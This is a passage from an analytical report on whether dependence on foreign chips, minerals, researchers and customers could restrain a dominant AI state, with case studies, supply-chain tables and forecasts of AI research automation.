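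It is still hard to say how much the markets mattered. Trump had other reasons to retreat. Bruegel saw no support in the United States for aggression against allies, and congressional elections were due in November. The Supreme Court was also about to rule on whether an emergency law authorized his earlier tariffs. A ruling against him could have removed the threat before Europe answered it. He may also have made the threat as an opening bid, never expecting to carry it out.

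The troops are the least convincing explanation for why Trump gave up the tariffs. Thirty-six soldiers could not have defended Greenland, and he announced the tariffs after they arrived, apparently in response. They may have helped deter an invasion, since American forces would have faced soldiers from several allied countries, but that would not explain dropping the tariffs.

The Greenland case is therefore weak evidence that dependence on European goods restrained the United States. At most, it suggests that dependence on foreign capital did, and a dominant AI state could still depend on foreign capital after it no longer needs foreign chips.

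### Russia's energy trade

In 2021 the EU bought about 45% of its imported gas from Russia, and Europe was the main market for Russian oil. Many European politicians, especially in Germany, had argued that this trade gave both sides a stake in peace. President Putin invaded Ukraine in February 2022 anyway. That year Russia cut off most of the gas it piped to the EU, but European governments continued to support Ukraine.

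Pham and Scholten's point that Russia could sell its energy elsewhere is truer of oil than of gas. Tankers can sail to India or China instead of Rotterdam, and the Council on Foreign Relations names China as the top buyer of Russian oil. Pipeline gas is harder to redirect, and Gazprom, the state gas company, lost most of its European sales and reported a heavy loss for 2023. Europe made up for most of the missing gas within about two years by importing liquefied gas from the United States and elsewhere and by using less. Separating was expensive for both sides, but each could manage without the other.

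Putin may have expected this. He may also have thought that Europe needed Russian gas too badly to resist him, in which case the trade encouraged the war. Or he may have expected to take Kyiv in a few days, before lost exports could matter, as many people in 1914 expected a short war. He also had aims in Ukraine that he valued far above gas revenue. Any of these would explain why the trade did not restrain him. The case doesn't show which explanation is right, but it is evidence against the belief that a large volume of trade is enough to restrain a state.

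### Narrow inputs and divided coalitions

In these cases, the size of the trade was a poor guide to how much it restrained anyone. The United States trades far more with the EU than it spends on Chinese magnets, but the magnet shortage led to the clearer American concession. This seems to be because buyers had no other supplier and the shortage reached factories within weeks. Buyers of Russian oil had other suppliers, and an embargo on ASML's machines would have taken longer to affect factories.

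The number of governments involved also mattered. China needed only one ministry to issue its April controls, which took effect the same day, while the EU needed 15 governments and several months to act. Partners have acted together before, when the Netherlands and Japan joined the United States in restricting sales of chipmaking equipment to China, but they did so under US pressure, and no government applies that pressure when the United States is the target.

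Unlike middle powers, China also does not rely on the United States for protection, so Washington could not threaten to withdraw troops or wartime support. A Dutch or Japanese government with an equally strong chokepoint would have to consider how the United States might retaliate outside trade. ASML's machines may therefore give the Netherlands less leverage than the rare-earth case suggests.

All the parties then began trying to reduce their dependence on each other. The IEA reports that new American refining projects and higher output in Malaysia slightly lowered China's share of rare-earth refining. China made self-sufficiency in advanced chips a central aim of its latest five-year plan, and European officials renewed their efforts to build payment systems that did not run through American companies. Such projects are slow. A new rare-earth mine takes about eight years on average to open,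 and only one company outside China sells the equipment for an important step in making the strongest magnets. The United States still depended on Chinese supplies more than a year and a half after the first controls.

None of these governments had AI that could design a substitute magnet, build the refinery and open the mine in a fraction of the usual time. A government with such AI might have judged the October controls differently. The IEA estimates that stockpiling eleven high-risk minerals would cost all the countries outside the dominant supplier less than $900 million a year in total. A leading AI state with a year's stock and the ability to replace the supply within a year could have refused the terms at Busan and waited for its own factories to open.

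## Foreign inputs to American AI chips

China's magnet controls mainly hurt carmakers. To do similar harm to the American AI industry, a trading partner would have to interrupt the industry's supply of accelerators, the chips that do the parallel calculations needed to train and run AI models. Without accelerators, the rest of a data centre is of little use. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of them. A single rack of AI servers holds more than 4,500 packaged chips, which make up over 95% of its value, according to *Chips see historic growth amid intensifying global competition* (LaRocca 2026).

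Nvidia relies on foreign suppliers at nearly every stage of producing its Blackwell accelerator. Each supplier's leverage over the United States depends on how long replacing it would take and how soon a cut-off would cause harm.

### From the mine to the data centre

Chipmaking uses small amounts of many minerals, and China refines most of those that are hardest to buy elsewhere. It produces about 98% of the world's raw gallium, which is used in some of the power converters in data centres and in lasers that carry data between servers. According to *New report shows US chip industry's reliance on China* (Ruberry, 2026), it also accounts for some 90% of the rare earths that chipmaking requires. Manufacturers use yttrium, for example, to protect the insides of plasma etching chambers. The nearest substitute for Chinese gallium is gallium recovered as a by-product at alumina refineries in other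 countries. Several did this until low Chinese prices made it unprofitable.

TSMC prints Blackwell's finest circuits with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, using machines that only ASML makes. Inside each machine, a laser from the German company TRUMPF hits droplets of molten tin about 50,000 times a second, turning them into a plasma that gives off EUV light. Glass lenses would absorb the light, so mirrors from Zeiss, another German company, direct it onto the wafer, the silicon disc on which the chips are made. The nearest substitute is to expose each wafer several times with older machines, as Chinese chipmakers do, but this adds steps and ruins more chips. Pham and Scholten cite assessments that China will not have a working EUV machine of its own before 2030.

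The United States would start from a better position than China, because an ASML subsidiary in San Diego builds the part of the company's lithography machines that produces the light. This also weakens any Dutch threat to stop selling the machines, because Washington could stop the light sources from leaving California.

Before each exposure, chipmakers coat the wafer with photoresist, a chemical that changes where light strikes it. Japanese companies, including JSR and Tokyo Ohka Kogyo, supply about 90 percent of the advanced kinds. The nearest substitutes come partly from the United States. Lam Research, in California, sells equipment that applies resist as a dry film instead of a liquid, and a JSR subsidiary makes resist in Oregon. But a chipmaker that changes its resist has to adjust and retest the whole printing process, which can take a year or more.

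TSMC then makes the processor itself. In 2025 it earned about 70% of the world's revenue from making chips to other companies' designs, and it made around 90% of the most advanced chips. Only Samsung and Intel have technology close to TSMC's.

The processor also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacks of memory chips placed beside the processor so that data travels only a short distance. SK Hynix, a South Korean company, sold more than half of the world's HBM in 2025, while Samsung and the American company Micron each sold about a fifth. Memory was a sensitive subject by July 2026, when chipmakers urged the White House to avoid broad interventions in the market, as Deutscher (2026) reports in *Chipmakers urge White House to avoid broad memory market interventions*. The Korean companies also use Chinese materials, parts and tools, which both are trying to replace in case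 Washington tightens its export controls, according to Chen (2026) in *Samsung, SK Hynix reportedly seek China-free chip tool buffer against US controls*. If China cut off these supplies, it could therefore disrupt the supply of Korean memory to American data centres.

Advanced packaging joins the processor to its memory. TSMC mounts both on a layer of silicon with very fine wiring, then mounts that layer on a base made from layers of insulating film. The Japanese company Ajinomoto supplies more than 95% of the film, and its nearest established competitor is also Japanese. Intel's packaging plant in New Mexico is the closest American alternative to TSMC's packaging lines. Companies such as Taiwan's Foxconn then assemble the finished accelerators into racks.

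### Where the suppliers' factories are

Apart from China, the countries in this chain are friendly to the United States, but their companies make some of their products abroad. American chipmakers spend roughly $27 billion a year on equipment and materials. They buy 95% of this from companies headquartered in the United States, Europe and Japan, according to an October 2026 study by the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), the American industry's trade body. But plants in those regions make only 68% of the total, as Liang and Wang (2026) report in *US chipmakers rely more on overseas production than supplier data suggests*. About a third, worth some $9 billion a year, therefore comes from factories elsewhere. Ruberry puts China's share at more than 5%, or at least $1.3 billion.

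A supplier's nationality and the location of its factory both matter because either government can interrupt a purchase. The supplier's home government can order it to stop selling, and the government that hosts the factory can stop the goods at the port. Micron has its headquarters in Idaho but has made its high-bandwidth memory (HBM) mainly in Taiwan and Japan. Its new Idaho plant should begin producing wafers in 2027. Until then, switching from SK Hynix to Micron would give a buyer an American supplier but would not move production to the United States.

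The SIA figures understate how much American AI depends on foreign inputs because they cover what chipmakers buy to make chips and leave out the finished processors that Nvidia buys from TSMC.

### Ranking the inputs

*Technological Chokepoints* (Sim, Smith and Kakkad, 2026) proposes a method for rating chokepoints in which substitution time is one factor among several. The method is meant to help governments set priorities, not to rank technologies definitively. The table ranks the inputs by substitution time alone. The times are rough estimates that assume the United States acts urgently, has plenty of money and gets no help from the supplier it has lost.

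| Input | Main foreign supplier | Nearest substitute | Time to replace | When a cut-off would reduce chip supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EUV machines | ASML, 100% | Repeated exposure with older machines | 10 years or more | Over several years |
| Advanced fabrication | TSMC, about 90% | Intel and Samsung | 5 years or more at the same scale | Within weeks |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix and Samsung, nearly 80% | Micron | 3–5 years | Within weeks |
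| Photoresist and packaging film | Japanese companies, 90% or more | Lam Research's dry resist; new film makers | 2–3 years | Within months |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC | Intel and the American company Amkor | 2–3 years | Within weeks |
| Gallium and rare earths | China, 90% or more | Reserves; refineries elsewhere | 1–3 years for chipmakers' needs | After stocks run out |

Past projects suggest how long replacing these foreign inputs might take. ASML shipped its first experimental EUV machines in 2006, and chipmakers began mass production with the technology only around 2019. TSMC announced its first advanced plant in Arizona in 2020 and reached volume production there at the end of 2024, with its own engineers and the full cooperation of its suppliers. A company that also had to develop the manufacturing process would need longer.

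Minerals rank last because chipmakers need so little of them, even though a new rare-earth mine takes about eight years to open. Chipmakers could outbid carmakers for whatever supply remained, and a small reserve would last them a long time. The American Enterprise Institute's *No Gas, No Chips* (2026) similarly argues that mineral reserves and pre-approved second suppliers could greatly reduce China's leverage, though it calls American self-sufficiency in chips unrealistic.

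The inputs that take longest to replace may not be the ones whose loss hurts soonest. If deliveries of EUV machines stopped, for example, existing machines would keep working until parts wore out. Pham and Scholten mention reports that ASML and TSMC have developed a way to disable the machines remotely if an invader seized them. A supplier that used such a switch against an ordinary customer could stop production at once, but would give other customers good reason to distrust it.

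In principle, Taiwan has the strongest chokepoint, because the United States would quickly feel the loss of TSMC's chips and take a long time to replace them. But Taiwan's government is among the least likely to withhold chips from Washington, because it relies on American weapons, and perhaps American forces, for protection from China. A Chinese blockade could cut off the chips against Taiwan's wishes, but the United States would then suffer the loss even if it had kept its promises. Dependence on TSMC therefore gives the United States a reason to defend Taiwan, but does much less to stop it from pressing Taiwan for concessions.

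South Korea is in a similar position, since it hosts American troops and its chipmakers also need Washington's permission for some of their business. SK Hynix has been negotiating licences for equipment at its plants in China, according to Radar Digital's *AI chips in the US* (2026). An American government facing a cut-off of memory chips could refuse those licences.

### What the Arizona factories change

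TSMC's planned investment in Arizona is now $265 billion, up from $165 billion in 2025. The money would pay for ten chip plants, according to a New York Times article cited by Goldstein (2026) in *Don't let Taiwan's silicon shield become a US silicon trap*. It is the largest part of a wider building programme, and LaRocca counts more than $770 billion of private investment in American chip projects announced since 2020. Tariffs may add to the pressure to build in the United States. In September 2026 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said that companies making chips there could get relief from planned duties, as Ma (2026) reports in *US plan for broader chip tariffs would deepen protectionism*.

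Taiwan's economy minister, Kung Ming-hsin, said in July 2026 that the United States was unlikely to match TSMC's capacity in Taiwan despite the Arizona expansion, according to Focus Taiwan's *U.S. unlikely to match TSMC's Taiwan production capacity* (2026). Kung had an incentive to say so, because Taiwanese voters worry about losing the industry and Taiwan's security depends partly on other countries needing its chips. But TSMC's plans supported his claim, since in 2025 the company expected Arizona eventually to hold about 30% of its capacity for its most advanced chips.

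An Arizona plant also has to import much of what it uses. When TSMC makes Nvidia's processors there instead of in Taiwan, the Dutch machines, their spare parts and much of the Japanese chemical supply have to be shipped to the United States. Taiwan's government can no longer block shipments of the processors, but the Dutch and Japanese governments can still slow or stop the plant. Building more plants also increases American purchases of ASML's machines for several years.

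American AI chips also depend on foreign plants after the wafers are made. TSMC produced its first Blackwell wafers in Arizona in October 2025 but had to send them to Taiwan for advanced packaging. David Feith, a former White House official, told a forum in Taipei that the United States would rely heavily on Taiwan's hardware makers for many years (Fan, 2026, *Taiwan's global AI role pivotal, US analyst says*). He said American investment was lagging in packaging, circuit boards and older types of chip, and warned that permits and labour restrictions could slow Taiwanese companies down. TSMC and Amkor signed a ten-year agreement in June 2026 to expand advanced packaging in the United States, which should eventually end the need to send wafers to Taiwan. Dependence on foreign memory will last longer. SK Hynix's plant in Indiana was still under construction in late August 2026, and it is meant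 to package memory chips that the company makes in South Korea.

The Arizona plants are still a hedge against a blockade of Taiwan. They could keep working for some time after one began, and the American government could take control of them in an emergency, though it would need TSMC's engineers to run them. Pham and Scholten approve of the plants for this reason. They object only to copying the entire supply chain, because that would weaken America's interest in protecting Taiwan. Goldstein has the opposite worry, that TSMC's investment will come to look like a large bribe that draws the United States into a war with China. Both worries could be right at different times. The plants tie the two countries together while they need Taiwan's packaging and know-how, and the tie would loosen only if American plants could do without both.

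### How long installed chips would last

If every foreign supplier stopped selling to American companies, the supply of new chips would stop, but the companies could at first still run all their current models on the chips they had already installed. How quickly they lost computing power would depend mainly on the age of those chips.

If the leader's compute has doubled every year and each chip lasts exactly five years, each year's purchases are twice the previous year's. The last five years' purchases are then in the ratio 16 : 8 : 4 : 2 : 1, from newest to oldest. Of every 31 units of compute, 16 are less than a year old and one is in its final year. After a cut-off, the fleet would lose 1/31 of its initial compute in the first year, 2/31 in the second and 4/31 in the third.

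| Time since cut-off | No cut-off | Chips last exactly five years | A fifth of chips fail each year | Five-year chips, with some new supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| One year | 200 | 97 | 80 | 112 |
| Two years | 400 | 90 | 64 | 121 |
| Three years | 800 | 77 | 51 | 124 |

The last column assumes that factories in Arizona and elsewhere keep delivering 30% of what the leader bought in the year before the cut-off, and that they can get the memory and packaging to go with it. These deliveries would keep the fleet from shrinking but add little to it.

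Rapid growth before a cut-off slows the loss of chips afterwards because more of them are new. If the leader had bought the same amount in each of the five years, 40 units would remain after three years instead of 77. The assumed five-year life may also be too short. Companies often retire accelerators because newer ones do more work with the same electricity. After a cut-off there would be nothing newer to install, so owners would keep old chips until they failed. But chips under heavy use can fail early, so the table includes a column in which age makes no difference.

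The greater loss would be in growth. After three years the leader would have less than a tenth of the compute it had planned. Companies would have to choose between training better models and serving customers, and prices would rise. Share prices that depend on AI data-centre spending would probably fall within days, so an American president would feel the effects of a cut-off long before the chips wore out. LaRocca cites a forecast by the SIA and Deloitte that the world will spend more than $4 trillion on AI data centres through 2028, up to $2.8 trillion of it on chips.

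The loss could be much more serious if a rival were still buying chips. Pham and Scholten put the American share of the world's high-end AI computing power at 74% and China's at about 15%, though they note that the Federal Reserve considers the data uncertain. Suppose the two countries start with 74 and 15 units, a cut-off hits only the United States, and China's compute doubles every year. After two years the United States would have 67 units and China 60. After three, China would be ahead by 120 to 57. If China's compute grew by only half each year, it would have 51 units after three years, slightly fewer than the United States.

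China is also short of advanced chips, so the faster case is unlikely, but even in the slower one the United States would lose most of its lead. This makes the threat frightening to Washington but unattractive to the Dutch, Japanese and South Korean governments, which would be helping China catch up. To carry it out, they would have to consider America's broken promise worse than a Chinese lead.

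In this example, a leader that brought replacement factories into production within three years would keep about three quarters of its original compute, or half if chips failed faster. If replacement took more than five years, it could lose nearly all of that compute. Replacing EUV machines and advanced fabrication would now take five years or more, unless the leader's own AI could shorten that time.

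### Pax Silica

Pax Silica is an American-led group of countries that aims to secure the supply of chips, minerals and other inputs to AI, mainly by reducing reliance on China. The State Department launched it in December 2025 with a non-binding declaration. According to the launch statement, quoted in NE Global's *U.S. launches "Pax Silica" initiative to unleash AI potential*, it is the first time countries have organised around computing power, silicon, minerals and energy as shared strategic assets. Members discuss joint investments, map their supply chains and coordinate the protection of sensitive technology.

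By November 2026, 25 countries had signed the declaration:

- **Asia, the Middle East and the Pacific:** Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Kazakhstan, the Philippines, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates
- **Europe:** Finland, Germany, Greece, Italy, Norway, Portugal, Sweden and the United Kingdom
- **The Americas:** Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, El Salvador, Panama, Paraguay and the United States

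The EU signed the Pax Silica declaration as a body in June (European Commission, *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration*, 2026). The Netherlands, home of ASML, takes part without having signed individually. Taiwan, home of TSMC, has not signed either and is an observer, along with Canada and Estonia. Some Dutch officials and companies feared that membership would bring more restrictions on ASML's sales to China.

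In mid-November 2026 ten members went further and signed the San Francisco Declaration on protecting sensitive AI technology. Combs (2026), in *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology*, lists them as the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. No EU country signed. *India, US, Eight Other Nations Sign Declaration To Secure AI Supply Chains* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026) reports that the ten agreed to treat the security of AI supply chains as a shared endeavour. *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (Radar Digital, 2026) reports that the declaration provides for five working groups and imposes no immediate trade restrictions.

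In *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, Bean acknowledges critics' complaints that the group is non-binding, unfocused and too centred on the United States, but still considers it the best-placed of its kind. Its non-binding declaration does not oblige partners to keep supplying the United States, or the United States to keep its promises to them. Pax Silica could prolong American dependence on its partners by steering investment to Japan or the Philippines instead of Arizona. It could also shorten that dependence, because a shared map of the supply chain would help Washington see which foreign inputs to replace first.

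## Foreign-born researchers and the automation of AI research

American AI laboratories depend on foreign-born researchers as well as imported chips. When Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, named 11 researchers for the company's Superintelligence Lab in June 2025, all were immigrants and seven came from China, according to Metz and Tan's *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research* (2025). A doctorate alone takes about five years, so a country that lost such researchers could not replace them quickly. But AI is becoming able to do their work, and the United States may stop depending on them before it stops depending on ASML or TSMC.

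### Counting foreign researchers

Laboratories seldom publish where their staff come from, so most studies look at who writes scientific papers. MacroPolo, a think tank that has since closed, counted people with a paper at the 2019 NeurIPS conference as top researchers, because the conference accepted only about a fifth of submissions. It used the country of a person's first degree as a rough guide to origin. MacroPolo (2020) found that 53% of the people in its sample worked outside the country where they had earned that degree. The Economist applied the same method to 600 random papers, with almost 4,000 authors in total, from the December 2025 conference. *Voices of Innovation*, by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, instead ranked researchers by how much they published and how often others cited them.

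The 2019 breakdown in the table comes from Sheehan and Zhuang's *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (2025), and MacroPolo's 2022 figure comes from KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics*.

| Year and study | Who counts as a top researcher | Origins of those at American institutions |
|---|---|---|
| 2019, MacroPolo | Authors of a sample of NeurIPS papers | First degree from the US 31%, China 27%, India 11%, Europe 11% |
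| 2022, MacroPolo | The same | First degree from China 38% |
| 2022, CSET | The most published and most cited researchers | Foreign-born or foreign-educated 70% |
| 2025, The Economist | Authors of 600 random NeurIPS papers | First degree from the US about 35%, China about 35% |

Roughly two thirds of top researchers in the United States therefore took their first degree abroad, in both 2019 and 2025. These figures cover only people who publish. The Economist warns that Chinese academics have more to gain from a NeurIPS paper, while much of America's best talent works in secretive laboratories. It counted 483 contributors to OpenAI's GPT-5, including marketing and design staff, and found that only 15% had a degree from a Chinese institution. A foreign first degree is also an unreliable indicator of current nationality, because many people who arrived as students have since become American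 citizens.

Between 2019 and 2025, China overtook the United States as an employer of these researchers. American institutions employed 59% of them in 2019, 42% in 2022 and 32% in 2025, while the Chinese share rose from 11% to 28% and then 37%. The proportion of NeurIPS authors with a Chinese first degree who stayed in China rose from about a third in 2019 to 68% in 2025. The United States still leads in AI, which suggests that chips and money matter more than the number of published researchers.

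### How people could restrain a state

The Dutch government can stop ASML from shipping a machine, but it cannot order a Dutch researcher in California to stop work. Researchers would restrain a coercive leader mainly by choosing to leave or to refuse certain tasks. Their home governments can influence those choices with job offers, appeals to loyalty or pressure on relatives.

A researcher who leaves does the most harm by joining a rival, because the rival gains their know-how, whereas withholding a chip only deprives a data centre of hardware. Yang Zhilin earned a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University, returned to China and in 2023 founded Moonshot, whose Kimi models are among the best that anyone can download.

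Few established researchers have left, however. Sheehan and Zhuang traced the 100 people in MacroPolo's 2019 sample who came from China and worked in the United States. In 2025, 87 of them were still there, ten worked for Chinese institutions and three had moved elsewhere. Those who stayed did so despite visa delays, pandemic travel bans and a series of prosecutions of Chinese scientists, many of which collapsed. Since so few left under these pressures, a tariff threat against Denmark would probably not lead many Danish researchers to leave. Younger researchers may be more willing to go. The Economist found that 12% of Chinese NeurIPS authors with a foreign graduate degree had returned to China in 2019, and 28% in 2025.

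Refusing to work has occasionally changed what a company does. In 2018 Google decided not to renew a Pentagon contract for analysing drone footage after thousands of employees protested, but the Pentagon found other contractors. Foreign staff take a bigger risk by protesting, because a worker on an H-1B, the main American visa for skilled employees, usually has 60 days after losing a job to find another sponsor or leave. Metz and Tan report that the Chinese researcher Yao Shunyu left Anthropic partly because its executives had publicly called China a security threat. Yao went to Google, so the United States did not lose a researcher.

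A government could also call its citizens home, but middle powers have few to call. Among the leading researchers in CSET's study, 50 came from China, 14 from India, 10 from the United Kingdom and 9 from Taiwan. China, America's chief rival, has the most people to withdraw. It could hurt American laboratories this way, but it would do so to win the AI race, whether or not Washington had kept its promises to anyone. The threat of a Chinese recall is therefore a poor guarantee to the Netherlands or Japan that Washington will keep its promises to them.

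### Visa fees, travel limits and recruitment

So far the American government has done more than any partner to interrupt the supply of foreign-born researchers. In September 2025 President Trump imposed a $100,000 fee on new H-1B petitions, mostly for people applying from overseas. Munis (2026), in *OpenAI and Nvidia CEOs didn't flinch at Trump's $100,000 H-1B visa fee*, reports that OpenAI's certified applications more than tripled between the first quarter of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026. Anthropic's rose from about 10 to nearly 60 and Nvidia's rose 19%, while Amazon, Google and Microsoft cut theirs sharply. Applications for the annual H-1B lottery fell from 343,981 to 211,600. A frontier laboratory can easily pay the fee for a researcher it badly wants, but many smaller employers cannot.

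In June 2026 a federal judge in Boston struck down the $100,000 H-1B visa fee as a tax that Congress had not authorised, and in July an appeals court kept it blocked, according to JURIST's *US appeals court continues ban on $100K fee for H-1B visas* (2026). Trump nevertheless extended the fee in September for another year, according to The New Indian Express' *Trump extends H-1B fee amid push to restrict foreign hiring* (2026). Meanwhile, the Department of Homeland Security proposed a fee of $103,265 through ordinary rulemaking, according to Bureaucracy Times' *A Court Struck Down the $100,000 H-1B Fee* (2026). These repeated attempts to impose a fee suggest that the administration does not fear losing many skilled foreign workers.

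The number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen 89% since 2017, and 80% in the last year alone, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). The data exclude talent based in China, so they are a poor guide to movement between China and the United States. The flow is also tiny compared with the 220,520 AI authors and inventors already in the United States. As with chips, cutting it off would at first mostly stop growth in their number.

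China restricts who can leave the country. In March 2025 its government reportedly advised AI executives not to visit the United States. Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026) reports that by May 2026 leading AI staff at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek needed official approval to travel abroad. ChinaTechNews' *Beijing further tightens exit-and-entry rules* (2026) reports that rules in force since 15 September let officials bar people from leaving if they are suspected of breaking technology-trade rules in ways that threaten industrial security. Later that month Bloomberg reported, as relayed by InternetUA (2026), that the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives also needed permission. These measures keep people in China but do not bring anyone back from California. They may also encourage emigration, because an ambitious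 student who expects to lose the right to travel has a reason to leave early.

China also recruits returning scientists through its Qiming Plan, which offers more than 700,000 yuan a year (about $100,000), research grants and help with housing. The European Commission set aside €500 million for 2025–27 to attract researchers in all fields to Europe, but Stanford HAI's figures for AI talent show little sign of a shift. Germany still lost more people than it gained in 2025, and Denmark gained only a handful. To use recruitment as leverage, European governments would have to offer frontier researchers pay and compute close to American levels.

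### How much of the research AI already does

In October 2024 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told investors that AI generated more than a quarter of the company's new code. A year later Dario Amodei of Anthropic said the share was about 90% for most of its teams. AI now writes most of the code at the leading laboratories. These companies sell coding tools, so they have an interest in quoting high figures. The figures also overstate how much work AI has taken over, since people still decide what to build and check much of the result. Amodei said that Anthropic might need as many engineers as before, or more, because each could concentrate on the hardest part.

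METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures how much work a model can do alone. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete half the time, measured in the hours a skilled person would need. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reports that time horizons on its largely software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. The longest was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. If that pace held, the longest time horizon would reach a working month (160 hours) by about September 2027 and a working year (2,000 hours) in the autumn of 2028.

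A model that fails half the time is still useful if its failures are easy to spot, because a laboratory can run it several times and keep the answer that passes the test. This works for making a program faster but not for choosing a research direction, where a bad answer may look as good as a right one for months. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. METR found that models were also improving on tasks that are hard to score, so the gap may reflect both slow progress on such tasks and the difficulty of seeing it.

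The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, expects AI to be able to replace the best human AI researchers soon. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), all the authors think such AI will probably arrive in 2027, unless governments or companies deliberately slow down. Earlier, the author who expected it soonest gave it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. Their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one laboratory. This is better evidence than a benchmark score because it concerns real research, but it covers only one laboratory, and a tool can make researchers much faster without being able to replace them.

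Ege Erdil, an AI researcher, expects automation to take longer. In a debate that Dwarkesh Patel published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (November 2026), Erdil gave about a 20% chance that a burst of AI-driven progress will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, and a median date of 2040 for full automation. AI Futures puts the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at 35–65%. Full automation is a broader milestone than replacing AI researchers, so dates for the two are not directly comparable, but the forecasts still differ about the next three years.

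### Whether automation makes researchers replaceable

A simple calculation shows how partial automation could make researchers matter more. Suppose a laboratory's staff take one year to complete a project, and AI can do a share *a* of the work ten times faster. The staff do the rest, and if half of them leave, their part takes twice as long. The laboratory's output, in projects a year, is then

1 / [(1 − a) + a/10] with all its staff, and 1 / [2(1 − a) + a/10] with half of them.

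| Share of work AI does | Output with all staff | Output with half the staff | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 50% | 1.82 | 0.95 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 5.26 | 3.45 | 1.81 |
| 99% | 9.17 | 8.40 | 0.77 |
| 100% | 10.00 | 10.00 | 0.00 |

At 90% automation, losing half the staff reduces the laboratory's research output by more than three times as much as it did before automation. The loss then shrinks quickly as AI takes over the last tenth of the work. On these assumptions, foreign researchers' leverage would peak shortly before it disappeared. Visa applications from OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies with the most access to automated coding, have risen, which fits the early part of this pattern, although both companies were also growing fast.

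The calculation assumes that nobody can replace the researchers who leave. If directing automated researchers took only a tenth as many people, American laboratories could fill those jobs from the third of their top researchers who earned their first degrees in the United States. Whether foreign staff still had leverage would then depend on how rare the skill of directing AI was. Laboratories now pay huge sums for a few individuals, which suggests that they consider some people nearly irreplaceable, but that could change once AI is good at choosing research directions. Those people would stay valuable for a year or two under the AI Futures forecast, and for longer given the gap that Kapoor and colleagues describe.

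Automation would also reduce the number of people who could object. A laboratory that employs 3,000 researchers cannot easily ignore a refusal by half of them, but if it needed only 50 people, it could choose them for their loyalty.

Automated researchers run on accelerators, so a leading state that replaced its immigrant staff with AI would rely less on Chinese and Indian graduates but more on foreign chipmakers such as TSMC and SK Hynix, at least until machines could build the chip plants as well.

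## Foreign customers and overseas revenue of AI companies

A laboratory that replaces researchers with accelerators has to buy the accelerators, and much of the money comes from customers in other countries. Foreign governments could reduce those sales by taxing American AI services, barring them from public contracts or favouring local suppliers. Fordham's reasoning about trade implies that these losses would restrain Washington only if the affected companies could influence the government.

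### How much American companies earn abroad

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, earned about a third of its 2025 revenue outside the United States, according to its draft share prospectus, which the Chinese financial site 东方财富网 summarised in *Anthropic IPO文件显示 Anthropic 2025年约三分之一营收来自美国以外市场* (2026). That was roughly $1.5 billion. Microsoft, Nvidia and Alphabet, which owns Google, each earned about half their revenue abroad, according to their annual reports.

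| Company | Period | Revenue from outside the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2025 | About 33% |
| Microsoft | Year to June 2025 | 49% |
| Alphabet | 2024 | 51% |
| Nvidia | Year to January 2025 | 53% |

The Microsoft and Alphabet figures cover everything the companies sell, including office software and advertising, so they show only roughly how much AI revenue comes from abroad. For OpenAI, the number of users gives a clue about foreign revenue. ChatGPT had more than a billion weekly users in August 2026, according to *Anthropic*, a profile by the technology research firm Sacra. That is nearly three times the population of the United States, so at least two thirds of them live elsewhere. Most users pay nothing, though, and those who do are probably concentrated in rich countries.

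A chip's billing address can differ from its user's location. Nvidia assigned each sale in the table to the country where it sent the bill. Singapore accounted for 18% of its revenue but less than 2% by shipping destination, because customers based elsewhere handle their invoices there. Taiwan's 16% included accelerators that manufacturers build into servers for American data centres. If every chip billed to Singapore and Taiwan had gone to an American user, Nvidia's foreign share of revenue would have been 19% instead of 53%.

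Anthropic's figure may instead understate foreign revenue. About 47% of its 2025 sales went through partners such as Amazon and Google, which resell Claude to their own cloud customers. If Anthropic's accounts treat the partner as the buyer, revenue from a Munich insurer that uses Claude through Amazon counts as American.

### Nvidia's sales to China

Nvidia has the longest record of losing foreign sales because of American policy. In October 2022 the US government barred it from selling its best AI chips to China. Nvidia designed weaker chips that stayed within the limits, and when officials tightened the rules a year later, it designed an even weaker one, the H20. Sales to China, including Hong Kong, were $17.1 billion in the year to January 2025, or 13% of Nvidia's revenue.

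On 9 April 2025 the US government told Nvidia it needed a licence to sell its H20 chip to China. Nvidia took a charge of $4.5 billion for stock and orders it could no longer use, and told investors it would lose about $8 billion of sales in the following quarter. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, called the export controls a failure, arguing that they had pushed Chinese companies to develop their own chips. In July, days after Huang met President Trump, Nvidia announced that officials had promised to grant the licences. Trump said in August that the government would take 15% of the revenue from those sales. In December he agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H200, a much stronger chip, in return for a 25% share.

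Huang's lobbying appears to have worked, but Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said the government had allowed the H20 sales as part of the deal over rare-earth magnets. Nvidia's losses and China's control of magnets both gave Washington a reason to relent. The percentage payments may matter more in the long run. A government that collects a share of foreign sales loses money when those sales stop, so it depends less on companies to tell it about the damage.

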